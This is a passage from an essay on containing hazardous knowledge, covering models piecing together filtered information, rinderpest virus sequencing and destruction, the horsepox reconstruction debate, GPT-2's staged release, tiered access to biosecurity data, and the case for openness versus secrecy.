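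The Paris experiment also tested an easy case, since the model had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect it with a new name. If a developer has filtered out everything about a dangerous method, the model has no existing concept to connect the hints to and would have to construct the method from its parts. But all these experiments used models that are now old. Current models routinely reason at length before answering and can search the web as they do. Such a model doesn't need to have combined the hints during training, because it can collect them afterwards, much as Morland did.

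### Rinderpest: destroying the virus and keeping its sequence

In 2011 rinderpest, a lethal cattle disease, became the second disease to be eradicated, after smallpox. As with smallpox, laboratories still held the virus. Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022), in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*, report that 44 laboratories in 35 countries held material containing the virus in 2011. By 2021 the known total had fallen to 14 institutes in 12 countries.

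Scientists were reluctant to destroy samples that might have historical or research value, so international agencies started a project called Sequence and Destroy in 2015. Laboratories in the project record a virus's complete genetic sequence before destroying the sample. *Identifying and Reducing Remaining Stocks of Rinderpest Virus* had presented sequencing as an incentive, because scientists could give up the dangerous material and keep the data.

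Britain's Pirbright Institute destroyed its last archived stocks of rinderpest virus on 14 June 2019 (Pirbright Institute, *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples*, 2019). Its staff had sequenced nearly 200 samples and destroyed more than 3,000 vials (Pirbright Institute, *Rinderpest destruction what happens next*). King, Rajko-Nenow and colleagues used the sequences to show that the African viruses belonged to one family rather than two, which fits the known history of the disease better (*Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates*, 2020).

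King and colleagues also say that they sequenced the samples so that scientists could recover the viruses if they ever needed them. By this report's definition, a complete sequence is a copy of the virus for anyone who can rebuild the virus from it. The project replaced the physical stock at Pirbright, a few thousand vials in one secure building, with digital files. The agencies expected laboratories to put the sequences in public databases, and nobody can recall a sequence once strangers have downloaded it.

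Replacing vials of rinderpest virus with digital files probably still improved safety. *Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases* describes the accidental use of laboratory stocks as the most likely way for rinderpest to return, and a file can't cause that kind of accident. But the review also notes that the advances in synthetic biology that made people more willing to destroy the virus may have raised the risk of somebody recreating it. The hazard has shifted from carelessness towards deliberate misuse, which requires skill and equipment that few people currently have. Cattle are no longer vaccinated against rinderpest, so an outbreak could spread quickly.

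The remaining rinderpest stocks also show how hard it is to destroy every physical copy of a virus. Several institute directors told Budke and colleagues that they did not know exactly what rinderpest material their institutes had stored. One approved laboratory found rinderpest where a search for tubes labelled "rinderpest" would have missed it, in samples of a different virus that had probably become contaminated in the late 1990s.

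In 2017, news emerged that a Canadian team had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed had died out in nature. The team published its work the following year and said it could lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that the benefit was doubtful and that the work made it easier to imagine someone recreating smallpox. Defenders answered that experts already knew such a reconstruction was possible, so the paper added little risk. In Bostrom's terms, the dispute was partly about whether demonstrating a known possibility creates a new hazard. He would answer that it can, because some people who had doubted the possibility or never thought about it now have a reason to try.

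### Limiting access before release

Because people cannot recall copies or reliably forget ideas, the best time to contain dangerous knowledge is before publication. One method is to publish in stages. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, saying that people might misuse the larger ones. It released bigger versions over the following months and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published their own version of the largest model, using the published description of the method and knowing that it worked.

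GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so delaying the full model's release prevented little damage. The delay did give OpenAI time to watch how people used the smaller versions, which is the main advantage of releasing in stages. But a developer can learn this way only until somebody else builds an equivalent model, and it can't control when that happens.

Another method is to permanently withhold the sensitive part from everyone except people who pass a check. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft published a study in *Science* about weaknesses in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They published the general findings but gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. Researchers who want access must state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and experts review each request. The material is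 divided into tiers, so researchers can request the less hazardous parts without needing approval for all of it. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication.

In 2026, a group of researchers that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed a more general system, also in *Science*. It would sort biological data into "Biosecurity Data Levels", named after the safety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay open, and controls would tighten for the small share that could most help an AI model predict or design dangerous properties in a pathogen. The proposal focuses on data because a developer can't train a model on data it can't get, and because recreating such data takes slow, expensive laboratory work.

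Vetting users makes leaks less likely but doesn't rule them out, and the risk depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose each approved user has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking the data, by carelessness or on purpose. With 20 users, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 18 per cent. With 2,000 users, it is 86 per cent in the first year alone. A system that answers users' queries without letting anyone download the whole dataset would reduce what a single leak could reveal, but it would be less convenient for researchers, who often want to analyse data in ways the operator hasn't planned for.

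### The case for openness

Restrictions on information hinder science. In January 2020, Chinese scientists put the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus online, and vaccine developers began work within days. If the developers had first needed a committee's approval to see the sequence, some would have started later, and delays in a pandemic lead to more deaths. Vetting tends to favour researchers at famous institutions, because reviewers can easily check who they are and why they want access. A capable scientist at a small university in a poor country may wait longer or not apply at all. Restricted data are also harder for outsiders to check, as LAION argued in defence of open datasets.

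The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, argued more broadly against secrecy. In organisations that keep secrets, access to them brings status and power, so the people who decide what should stay secret have a personal interest in restricting more. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a restriction protects the public or hides an official's mistake. Kantrowitz argued that openness is better than secrecy even for military strength, at least in peacetime.

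Bostrom accepts much of this. He agrees that restrictions have often served special interests, and thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of the information are so much larger. But he replies that some information does have serious downsides, and that future discoveries may produce more of it. He also points out that governments and funders have milder options than censorship, such as investing less in discovering certain things, which doesn't require anyone to keep a secret.

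The case for openness is strongest for information that many people can use to protect themselves, such as the sequence of a virus that is already spreading. Defenders urgently need that sequence, and attackers gain relatively little from it. The case is weaker for data that would mainly help someone create a new threat, especially if a few dozen specialists could do most of the useful research with it. Warren's comparison of mistakes applies here too, because a committee can publish a restricted dataset later but can't take back a published one.

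That difference could also justify almost unlimited secrecy, because someone can imagine a disaster from nearly any discovery. Each restriction should therefore expire on a set date, and the data should then become public unless outside reviewers find a specific reason to keep them closed. The incentives that worried Kantrowitz would remain, but officials would have to defend each restriction repeatedly to people who gain nothing from it.
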